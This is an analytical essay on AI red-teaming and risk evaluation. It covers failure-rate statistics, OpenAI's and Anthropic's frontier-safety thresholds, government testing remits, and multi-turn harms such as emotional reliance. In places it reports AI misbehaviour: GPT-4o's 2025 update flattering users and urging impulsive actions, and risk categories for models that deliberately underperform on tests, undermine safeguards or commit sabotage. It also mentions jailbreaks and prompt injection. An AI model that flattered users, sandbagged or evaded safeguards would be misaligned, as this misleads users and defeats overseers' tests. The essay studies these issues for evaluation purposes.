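The measure in the table specifies ten attempts because a failure rate can be almost meaningless without the number of attempts. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a red team that tries one jailbreak, succeeds and stops will report a failure rate of 100%. If it also tries 99 jailbreaks that don't work, the rate falls to 1%, although the model has the same weakness.

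Repetition can distort a score in the other direction if testers count an attack as successful when any of many tries works. Suppose a request gets a harmful answer 1% of the time and each try is independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten tries and 98% for 392.

The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined. One jailbreaking method had 392 tries at each request and scored 89%, while its rival had one try and scored 31%. The original study concluded that the first method was more effective, but the scores don't show that, because extra tries alone can raise a score. Chouldechova and colleagues put another study's harmful requests to one of Meta's Llama 2 models 50 times each, with no jailbreak and at a setting that makes answers more random. Of those requests, 83% succeeded at least once.

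The right number of attempts depends on the threat model. If the phone company suspends suspicious accounts after ten attempts, the ten-attempt figure is the useful one, at least until scammers start opening accounts in bulk.

The judge, whether a person or another model, also affects the scores. Suppose two systems both fail on half of all requests, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers. Their measured failure rates can still differ if the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the measured rates average 60% for one system and 46% for the other. This would happen if the judge caught 90% of the first system's failures and wrongly flagged 30% of its acceptable answers, but caught 76% of the second system's failures and wrongly flagged 16% of its acceptable answers.

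Even an accurate failure rate doesn't measure severity. Wang and colleagues point out that one set of instructions for a biological weapon may be more serious than a hundred minor violations. Stating the harm clearly makes a meaningful score possible, but testers still have to report how many attempts they made, how they judged success and how bad each failure was.

### Somebody who can act on the result

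Friedler and colleagues think finding vulnerabilities is of little use without a plan and the resources to deal with them. At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks and the product teams are responsible for fixing them. In one case, the red team found that a video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could upload a specially made file and potentially reach the company's internal resources. The developers updated the tool and isolated it from the network. An exact description of a harm makes such repairs easier because developers can tell which part failed.

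Even a fixable problem persists unless the people who can fix it hear about it and respond. Sinha and colleagues describe how researchers found a way to extract training data from language models and reported it to OpenAI, which patched the flaw. Google later released models with the same flaw.

However, many weaknesses in AI systems are worth looking for even though they have no known fix. Prompt injection is an example. Bullwinkel and colleagues say developers must assume that a model given untrusted text could produce any output, including private information it has received. Knowing this doesn't help an engineer patch the model, but it is a good reason to make an email assistant ask its owner before sending attachments. Sinha and colleagues compare such weaknesses to Spectre, a class of flaws in computer processors that manufacturers generally can't patch. The industry blocks the specific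 attacks it can and adds other layers of defence. Majumdar and colleagues likewise think organisations benefit from knowing about possible failures that they choose not to address.

A finding without a fix could also stop a release, although none did in the six exercises Feffer and colleagues examined. Test results can change a release even when they identify nothing to repair. In 2025, several developers added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that their models could help with biological weapons.

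The third premise is therefore reasonable only if "act" includes restricting a product, delaying it or warning people about it. Who receives the result also matters, because a developer can't fix a fall in the hiring of junior workers by patching its product, but a government could respond to it.

### Limited effort and the order of work

Even large companies can't test everything thoroughly. Microsoft's red team began to automate much of its work when the number of AI products made fully manual testing impractical. A practitioner told Singh and colleagues that her team red-teams only major releases, because testing every small change would be expensive and would slow down experiments. Drawing on cybersecurity, where red teams face the same problem, Sinha and colleagues recommend writing down a threat model and starting with the weaknesses that pose the greatest risk and that attackers are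 most likely to exploit. OpenAI's safety framework also limits which risks it tracks, and one of its five criteria is that the risk can be measured.

Limited resources are a good reason to run some tests before others, but not to leave the rest out permanently. Suppose a team has 100 days. The first 20 days spent on the passcode scam will probably reveal the easiest attacks, and the next 20 will reveal fewer. At some point, another day on the scam will be worth less than a day spent reading transcripts without a particular problem in mind, even if the scam is the most serious harm on the list. When that happens depends on how quickly the returns fall, so deciding how to divide the effort calls for an explicit model.

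Another drawback of ranking harms by their known likelihood is that evaluators have little evidence about a harm nobody has looked for, so they may rank it low and leave it untested. Sinha and colleagues want threat models to be grounded in reality, but they partly allow for this problem by accepting speculative ones as a way to discover new attacks, especially for researchers.

### Present harms that are hard to measure

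The four premises, applied strictly, would give low priority to some very common harms. One of Microsoft's eight lessons is that "responsible AI harms", which include hate speech, stereotyping and bad answers to people in distress, are "pervasive but difficult to measure". Security flaws are usually reproducible and easy to explain, but when a prompt produces a stereotype, the red team may not know how likely it is to recur, why it happened, or whether others would agree it was harmful.

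Microsoft tests for these harms anyway. To look for gender bias in an image generator, its red team wrote prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without specifying their gender. The team then generated 50 images from each prompt and labelled the people by hand. This gives a fair idea of how often the generator draws secretaries as women, but testers who agree on every label could still disagree about whether the right share is half or the share among real secretaries.

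A developer could settle the question for its own product by writing a rule into the specification. The same 50 images would then count as the kind of product test that Wang and colleagues favour. Whether a bias is "abstract" therefore depends only on how precisely someone has specified it so far. Some biases don't need a new rule to count as failures. Few people would dispute, for example, that the careers chatbot failed when it advised women to ask for lower salaries.

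When a harm is common but hard to measure, it makes more sense to spend some of the budget on measuring it better than to give it lower priority. Microsoft is doing this for users in distress. Its red team is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that describe realistic situations, give examples of acceptable and risky responses, and sort the possible harms by severity.

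### Testing beyond the specification

Wang and colleagues also want red teams to look for harms outside the specification, partly to show the developer where it is incomplete. For example, a company without a clear policy on hate speech may have a product that refuses some of it and amplifies the rest. They add that red teams should anticipate future risks, since a specification can't cover threats that didn't exist when it was written. Their position is therefore about which harms to prioritize, and it allows much of the testing critics want.

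In a section on "alternative views", they consider a rival approach in which researchers adopt a common standard of harm, perhaps one agreed by the industry, and record how AI systems violate it, whatever the developer's own policy. They concede that testing against product policies may not fully capture AI's risks to society, even if red teams also look beyond those policies. They also acknowledge a difficulty with models whose weights anyone can download, because users can retrain them and remove the developer's safeguards.

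They reply that a common standard would force researchers to make ethical judgements about what is harmful, which depend heavily on context and often lack consensus. That is true, but a product specification also contains ethical judgements, which the developer has already made. Testers who use the specification can agree on whether the product broke its rules without agreeing that the rules are good.

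That may be enough for a company checking its own product before release. But a school district choosing a tutoring chatbot had no say in the developer's rules, so if it wants to know whether pupils can still do algebra without the chatbot, it will probably have to write that target itself.

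## How companies and governments select the risks they test

The tests that determine whether a powerful new AI model is released cover risks that companies and governments listed in advance, using rules about which risks deserve a test. In practice, these rules define what counts as a risk. If a harm meets the definition, someone writes a threat model, builds a test and prepares safeguards. A harm that doesn't meet it may still be real, and other people in the company may be working on it, but no test result about it is likely to delay a release.

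Several of the largest AI developers publish their rules in safety frameworks. These usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer says it will require stronger safeguards.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains an unusually explicit rule. OpenAI tracks a capability if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

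1. Plausible: somebody can describe a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: thousands of people could die or suffer grave injuries, or the economic damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: the same kind of attacker could not have caused the outcome, on that scale or at that cost, with the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI. ("Frontier" refers to the most capable models.)
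5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists.

A risk can meet all five criteria without ever having caused harm. OpenAI notes that it may need strong safeguards against harms that have never happened.

The 2021 date matters because if OpenAI instead compared each new model with everything people could already use, including last year's models, each release might add only a little and none would ever look new. But the framework does let OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, judges that the overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than the rival.

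In 2025 OpenAI decided that three capabilities met the criteria: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. It set a High and a Critical threshold for each. A model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if, for instance, it meaningfully helps someone with a basic technical background create a known threat. OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and at the Critical level it also needs them during development. OpenAI's biological tests follow the stages of making and using a weapon, from the first idea to the weapon's release.

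According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was still applying this framework in September 2026, when its model Astra became the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had promised that August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), to extend the framework so that its safeguards work together across training and release.

The table applies the criteria to four risks. Entries in ordinary type are OpenAI's verdicts or follow from its decision to track the risk. Entries in italics are rough judgements that did not come from OpenAI.

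| Risk | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable | OpenAI's decision in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a novice make a known biological weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tracked |
| Helping someone build a nuclear weapon | *Doubtful* | Not fully | Yes | *Probably* | *Yes* | Research category |
| Swaying an election by mass persuasion | *Yes* | *Partly* | *Doubtful* | *Partly* | *Partly* | Outside the framework |
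| Fewer entry-level jobs | *Yes* | *Partly* | *Possibly* | *Doubtful* | *No* | Not listed |

Nuclear weapons could do the most damage of any risk in the table, yet they have a weaker status than biological weapons. OpenAI explains that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, that a builder would also need fissile material and special equipment, and that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. These reasons concern how plausible the harm is as well as how well it can be measured. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse requests for help with nuclear weapons and tests whether they do.

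The risk to entry-level jobs fails a different criterion, that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable". Suppose, with invented figures, that two million young people in one country each earn $25,000 a year less than they otherwise would, for four years. The total loss would be $200 billion, which is arguably severe enough to qualify. But it builds up slowly, and a government that notices it can pay for training or subsidise hiring, so the risk fails this criterion even if everybody agrees that it is happening.

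In OpenAI's framework, the "measurable" criterion applies to a capability, not to the harm it might cause. OpenAI justifies tracking self-improvement by pointing to a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities" whose harmful consequences would be hard to predict. Self-improvement still meets the criterion because testers can measure how well a model does research. The same reasoning could help other risks with vague consequences qualify, including persuasion.

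### Persuasion leaves the list and comes back

OpenAI (2023) chose the categories of its first framework differently, looking for the smallest set of "tripwires" that any catastrophe it could reasonably envision would have to cross. A capability could therefore be included because many disasters depend on it, even if it harms few people by itself. Persuasion fitted well because it could help someone interfere with an election or trick an employee into revealing a secret. It became one of four tracked categories, along with cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy.

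OpenAI defined four levels of persuasive ability. At the low level, a model's writing is about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and at the medium level it matches typical human work, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. A high-level model would be as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and a critical-level model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI said it would not release a model that still scored above medium with safeguards in place.

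Testers could have checked the medium level with a fairly ordinary experiment. Some people would read a newspaper opinion piece, others would read the model's article on the same subject, and the testers would compare how far each group's views moved. The high level, unlike the lower ones, could block a release, but it is much less clear how anyone would test it, since testers could not recruit a country-wide change agent for comparison. OpenAI admitted that its thresholds were speculative and said it would refine them.

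In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories in its Preparedness Framework. It gave two reasons, that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that persuasion does not fit the criteria for inclusion. It didn't say which criterion persuasion fails. Severity seems the most likely, because OpenAI measures severe harm in deaths, grave injuries and dollars, and a stolen election has no obvious dollar value. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the measures meant to replace the category, including investigations of misuse and restrictions on using OpenAI's products for political campaigning or lobbying.

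OpenAI's framework kept some parts of its old persuasion category, which had included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information). In 2025, OpenAI moved deception to a research category on undermining safeguards, and social engineering to one on long-range autonomy. It mainly dropped persuasion's effect on the public.

Persuasion returned in May 2026, when OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* listed four risks: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and "harmful manipulation", which includes election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models names the same four. OpenAI (2026) published the document to explain how its practices align with new legal requirements, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained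 the foundation for managing the most serious risks. So persuasion probably returned because European regulators had listed it, not because OpenAI had changed its mind about the criteria.

Manipulation also returned without a threshold. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks and describes tiers of capability for them, but it has no tiers for manipulation. It thinks monitoring after release may deal with that risk better than testing before release.

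Much of the harm in an influence operation comes from coordination, which a test of the model alone will mostly miss. Suppose someone uses 400 accounts to ask a chatbot for polite posts about a candidate for mayor, one post per account. A tester who looked at any single request would find nothing wrong with it, but an analyst who can see all the accounts might notice that they were opened in the same week and paid for with the same card.

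Monitoring can find people who are misusing a model, usually after some of their posts are out, but it can't easily show whether a new model is more persuasive than the last one, which is what OpenAI's 2023 levels were meant to measure. An experiment before release can show this. A company worried about manipulation has reason to do both, and the experiment would probably cost little compared with the laboratory studies that developers already run on biological weapons risks.

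In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes settings. Another leading developer removed the same risk from its list that year.

### The search for "unknown unknowns"

OpenAI (2023) called its list of categories "almost certainly not exhaustive". It therefore made the search for "unknown unknowns", catastrophic risks that nobody had yet identified, one of the framework's five main elements. The company's Preparedness team was to watch for these risks, argue for new categories, and report monthly on this and its other work to the company's leaders, its board and an internal safety group.

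The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework no longer uses the phrase "unknown unknowns" or describes a separate process for finding them. OpenAI doesn't mention this omission in its list of twelve key changes, although it does say there that safety drills will get lower priority.

OpenAI says it will review the risk categories it tracks periodically, or when it learns something significant, and will review the whole framework at least once a year. It draws on its own research, outside experts and government agencies to decide which capabilities pose a risk of severe harm. It also kept a fast track for urgent cases. OpenAI says it may learn of safety incidents from sources including automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press.

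OpenAI can therefore still learn about new risks, and its staff may well look for them without a published instruction to do so. But most of these arrangements take effect only after somebody has noticed a possible risk. In 2023, a named team had to look for new categories of risk even when nobody had raised a concern, and outsiders could have asked OpenAI what that team had found.

### Anthropic's thresholds

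Anthropic has no equivalent of the five criteria. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out four thresholds directly:

- significant help for people with basic technical training in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- the ability to replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones
- misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) in positions where sabotage could make a later global catastrophe much more likely
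- automated research in fields where very fast progress could threaten international security

The policy took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, which OpenAI tracks, or for persuasion. Anthropic says it cares about other risks too and handles them through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

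Even companies that track the same risk can set very different thresholds. One of Anthropic's tests for automated research is whether AI capabilities are improving at twice the normal rate, with two years' worth of progress in one, probably because AI is doing much of the work. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical level is whether, for several months running, a new generation of models arrives in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. If AI progress became three times as fast, Anthropic would probably have to declare its threshold met, while OpenAI could still be well short of its own.

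Anthropic makes its choice of risks easier to challenge in one respect. Every three to six months, it must publish a risk report stating the criteria it used to decide which catastrophic risks to assess. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes "Threat modeling is sufficient" among the numbered claims in its argument about misaligned models. This claim is hard to support because it requires arguing that no important route to harm is missing, but stating it gives critics a definite claim to dispute, which a bare list of categories would not.

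### Rules from governments

Governments have mostly set lower severity thresholds than companies have. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to manage catastrophic risks, and OpenAI uses the Act's threshold in its governance framework. That threshold is met when a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The Act also counts serious injuries. OpenAI's own threshold is "thousands" of deaths or "hundreds of billions" of dollars in damage. If those mean 2,000 deaths and $200 billion, it is about 40 times higher than the Act's for deaths and 200 times higher for financial damage.

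If a model acting with no meaningful human oversight launched a cyberattack that shut down a city's hospitals, and 80 patients died, California would count that as a catastrophe. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the harm would not count as severe unless many more people were gravely injured or the economic damage was enormous. Anthropic sets no numerical threshold. It reserves "catastrophic" for the worst potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and says it will deal with statutory definitions in separate documents. Both companies therefore use one list of risks for their own purposes and another to meet legal requirements.

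California's threshold is the easiest of these to apply after harm has occurred, because a court can count deaths. But it requires a single incident, so it leaves out damage that builds up across many uses.

The EU takes a broader approach. The safety chapter of its voluntary code names only four risks, but signatories must also follow a structured process to identify other risks that meet the legal definition of systemic risk, starting from broad headings such as public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A company can conclude that it has none to add, but it must go through the process, and the European Commission's AI Office can ask about the result.

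The code also requires a developer's evaluations of a systemic risk to include some open-ended testing, which looks for problems without specifying them in advance. This testing is meant to find unexpected behaviour and the limits of what the model can do. Most rules require less. However, its purpose is to understand a systemic risk that the developer has already identified, so a team could meet the requirement by exploring only problems related to cyberattacks, for example. The code sets no separate minimum for the amount of open-ended testing. OpenAI's framework, which serves as its public summary for the code, describes evaluations of "specific threats and risk scenarios" and expert red teaming, but doesn't mention open-ended testing. This is weak evidence about what OpenAI does, because a summary can leave things out.

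The American and British government institutes that test advanced models have narrower remits. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said that its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. "Demonstrable" could mean that the harm has already happened, or only that testers can demonstrate the dangerous ability. The second reading fits the department's examples better, since they include biosecurity and there has been no AI-assisted epidemic. On that reading "demonstrable" is close to OpenAI's "measurable", and it has the same weakness, which is that it excludes risks that nobody yet knows how to test.

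Britain had renamed its own institute in February 2025, from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on freedom of speech. Fraud and child abuse would probably not reach California's threshold or OpenAI's, since each case usually has few victims, but a government that runs the police has an obvious reason to include them. The phone assistant that asks bank customers for their passcodes, which is on none of the lists of catastrophic risks, would be a natural system for the British institute to test.

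### Whether a risk should have to be measurable

Of OpenAI's five criteria, measurability most directly affects what evaluators do, and there are good reasons for it. If a company claims to track a risk but has no test for it, no result can embarrass the company or delay a product. OpenAI decides before testing what score will indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. It can still weigh other evidence, but a bad result is harder to explain away when the company has already set the score. A long list of risks without tests would look more responsible than OpenAI's three categories but might constrain the company less.

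Whether a risk can be measured depends partly on who has tried to measure it. Tests for biological weapons exist because companies and governments paid biologists to write them. A risk that nobody has paid to test will look unmeasurable, so a strict rule that lists only measurable risks will exclude it. The company that applies the rule also decides which tests to fund, and it has one less reason to fund a test for a risk that isn't on its list.

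OpenAI's wording leaves unclear whether a risk counts as measurable before a test for it exists. The framework counts a risk as measurable if OpenAI "can construct or adopt" suitable tests, which should include risks that nobody has built a test for yet. But when OpenAI announced the framework, it described the tracked categories as areas where it already has "mature evaluations". The framework's version would exclude only risks that can't be measured even after a serious attempt, and it seems much easier to defend.

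OpenAI also treats doubt differently depending on whether a risk is on its list. For listed risks, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. It restricted Astra in August 2026 on preliminary evidence, weeks before it concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. The same kind of doubt doesn't lead to such precautions when a risk is left off the list because no good test exists.

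OpenAI created research categories for capabilities that could lead to severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria, either because nobody can measure them rigorously or because they are dangerous mainly in combination with something else. The five categories are long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better measurements for each, review the findings periodically, and share summaries where it can.

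Some of OpenAI's research categories already affect its decisions. If OpenAI finds that a model deliberately underperforms on tests, for example, it has to find a way around the problem or assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do. But a research category has no High or Critical threshold of its own and no deadline for building a test, so it could stay a research category indefinitely.

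The reply also doesn't help with persuasion, which OpenAI left out of the research categories as well. Leaving it out would be consistent with OpenAI's criteria if persuasion lacks the potential to contribute to severe harm, which even a research category must have. But persuasion belonged in a research category if the problem was measurement. OpenAI says it has continued to study how persuasive its models are. But in May 2026, two and a half years after publishing four levels of persuasive ability, it called its approach to manipulation "exploratory", explaining that the risk area was new.

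A company can act on a risk before a test gives a clear answer, as Anthropic has done. Its threshold for automated research covers a doubled rate of progress, whether observed or expected. Citing a securities filing, Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company decided in November 2026 that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before the filing, Anthropic had said that its newest model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the expected direction of the company's research.

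A forecast like this can give more warning than a test of a finished model. But outsiders can't rerun it as they could a benchmark, and a company under commercial pressure could just as easily forecast that a threshold is still far away. Ease of measurement still influences what Anthropic tests. Its threshold covers research in energy, robotics and weapons as well as AI, but for now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because that is "more tractable to assess". A better reason is that faster AI research could bring on all the other threats.

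A more careful version of the measurability rule would separate listing a risk from scoring it. A company could list any plausible and severe risk, state that it has no adequate test, and set a date by which it will publish what it tried. Until then it would have to argue from weaker evidence, such as forecasts, incident reports or expert judgement, and readers would know that no test supported the argument. The list would be longer and look less rigorous, but companies would find it harder to drop a risk like persuasion without saying which criterion it failed.

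## Harms that no single answer reveals

A company can list a harm to test for and still miss it if its tests grade one answer at a time. Suppose a man who has just moved to a new city talks to a chatbot every evening. On Monday he says he is too tired for a colleague's birthday drinks, and the chatbot replies that it's fine to rest. On Thursday he says his sister doesn't understand him, and the chatbot says that sounds painful and that he can always talk about it here. Both replies are kind, and most graders would pass them. By spring he has turned down thirty invitations and stopped phoning his sister. The problem is that the chatbot gave the same sort of answer every time, and a grader who reads only one answer can't see that.

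A typical safety benchmark starts a new conversation with each prompt, so it can't show what happens when one person gets 1,000 acceptable answers.

Some failures that appear late are easier to catch. If a model behaves worse as a conversation goes on, a long enough test will contain a bad reply for a grader to find. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that open-source models responded safely 85–100% of the time at the first turn, but that this did not reliably predict their later behaviour. *CompanionSafe* (2026), which tests companion chatbots in 1,300 simulated settings, found that safety risks increased as conversations grew longer. Longer test conversations are a good remedy for this problem, but they wouldn't help the man in the new city unless somebody also graded the pattern, because his transcripts contain no bad reply at any length.

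Grading patterns is difficult too, because heavy reliance on a chatbot isn't always harmful. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, studied 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from the companion services Character.AI and Replika. They looked for behaviour linked to emotional overreliance, meaning reliance that becomes compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens the user's own judgement. They found it in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Visible harm appeared in 10.5% of the conversations, or about 12. A grader who read one message at random would therefore usually see nothing, and one who treated every sign of overreliance as harm would usually have no harm to point to. (A transcript can't show most of what happens offline, so 12 may be too low.)

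### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a developer missing this kind of problem is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning more prone to unwarranted agreement or flattery. OpenAI published two accounts of what happened.

The cause was a combination of changes in training. OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers with several "reward signals" and adjusting the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the use of memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The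 model began to validate people's doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions.

The update did well in the tests before release. OpenAI's evaluations on fixed sets of prompts "generally looked good", and the small number of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers about subjects such as suicide and health. No release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were already studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

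Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

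OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. It attributed the lapse partly to people having begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier.

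This case is only partly an example of a harm that no single answer reveals, because a tester who had shown the model a terrible business plan could probably have caught the flattery in one answer. OpenAI's staff had also been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so the failure was not unexpected, but the company had no test for it. The failure came in the same month that OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework.

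The user trial involved real people and a comparison with the old version, which most safety tests lack, but it measured whether people liked the model. In its shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it "focused too much on short-term feedback". Later experiments suggest that short trials of this kind will tend to favour sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without telling them which was which. Of these people, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful.

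People's preference for chatbots that seek a personal relationship may also fade. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), people first rated these chatbots 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than chatbots that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to four points. A developer who tested only one conversation would have overestimated the later difference almost threefold.

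### What trials of prolonged use have found

Several research teams have followed chatbot users for weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run jointly by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid ChatGPT users to stop using AI. The table gives the main results of these two trials and of the longest experiments by Kirk's and Ibrahim's teams. Effects in standard deviations (SD) are measured relative to how much people ordinarily vary, and an effect of 0.2 is conventionally considered small.

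| Trial | People and length | What it compared | A difference it found | Where it found none, or could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people, four weeks | Text and two voice modes, on three kinds of topic | Voice users less lonely than text users by 0.03–0.04 on a scale of 1 to 4, at equal use | Chatbot against no chatbot |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 people, four weeks | Relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions of a model | Sadness when conversations ended, up 6 points out of 100 | Emotional and social health |
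| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 people, three weeks | Sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and no chatbot | Satisfaction with real-life social contact 5.51 with the sycophantic chatbot, 5.70 with the neutral one, out of 7 (0.20 SD) | Time spent with others, intellectual humility |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 people, two weeks | Two weeks without AI against one day | Loneliness down 0.10 SD | Mood, general well-being, working time |

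The OpenAI and MIT trial can't establish that ChatGPT makes people lonely, though press coverage could easily leave that impression. Heavier users ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes a day, and a lonely person may well talk for longer. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, as did socialising, but every group used a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out the time of year as the reason. The average participant used the chatbot for only 5.3 minutes a day, so the trial involved few people like the man in the new city.

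Kirk and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that one conversation is too short a test. They made a model warmer or colder by adjusting its internal activity, then had people talk to it every weekday for a month. By the end, people who talked to the warmer versions scored about 6 points higher out of 100 on wanting AI companionship in the future. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation, and the researchers found no such effect a month later. They did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so the contrast is only suggestive. People who spent the month discussing emotional topics also had slightly worse emotional health (0.06 SD) than those who discussed politics.

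In the three-week sycophancy trial, people who used the sycophantic chatbot became almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They saw other people as much as the neutral group did but enjoyed it a little less. The researchers chose topics on which agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so ordinary use might have a smaller effect. They registered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, and their main measures, how people saw themselves and how understood they felt by others, showed no clear change.

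Zhao and colleagues' result best fits the idea of a harm without a bad answer. Their participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and some said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. A grader would find nothing wrong with a good recipe from ChatGPT, but it may have replaced a phone call to the user's mother. Participants who gave up AI for two weeks also reported seeing more people in person, and two weeks after the trial they were still 0.16 SD less lonely than the comparison group.

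The results warrant caution because participants knew they were abstaining, which may have influenced their answers, and because only 74% of the one-day group finished the trial, compared with 86% of the two-week group. Also, among those who abstained for two weeks, about as many reported little or no change in their social lives as reported an improvement.

Longer studies are rarer and provide weaker evidence. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It linked sustained AI companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. But it did not assign anyone to use a chatbot, and most of the original group had dropped out.

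Together, these trials suggest that a large average harm over a few weeks is unlikely, but they are much less informative about the people most at risk. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed over three million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. An average over a thousand mostly light users could hide serious harm to five of them.

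### How developers test for emotional reliance

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests and estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). By February 2026, more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so the same share would have been about 1.35 million people.

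OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about reliance. An automated grader judged that the model complied with OpenAI's policy 97% of the time, up from 50% for the previous version. Human experts found a smaller improvement, with the updated model giving 42% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. Clinicians rating answers in this and related areas agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so a score close to 100% partly reflects whose judgement the grader follows. OpenAI also reported over 95% reliability in long conversations, but that test covered self-harm and suicide, not reliance.

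The tests have since become more realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on models released that August, describes tests in which a simulated user's next message depends on what the model has just said. These tests grade every reply, whereas OpenAI's earlier tests graded only the final one. The scores below are the share of replies that did not violate policy in deliberately difficult conversations.

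| Subject | Previous ChatGPT model (June 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.989 | 0.961 |
| Mental health | 0.991 | 0.981 |
| Self-harm | 0.967 | 0.901 |

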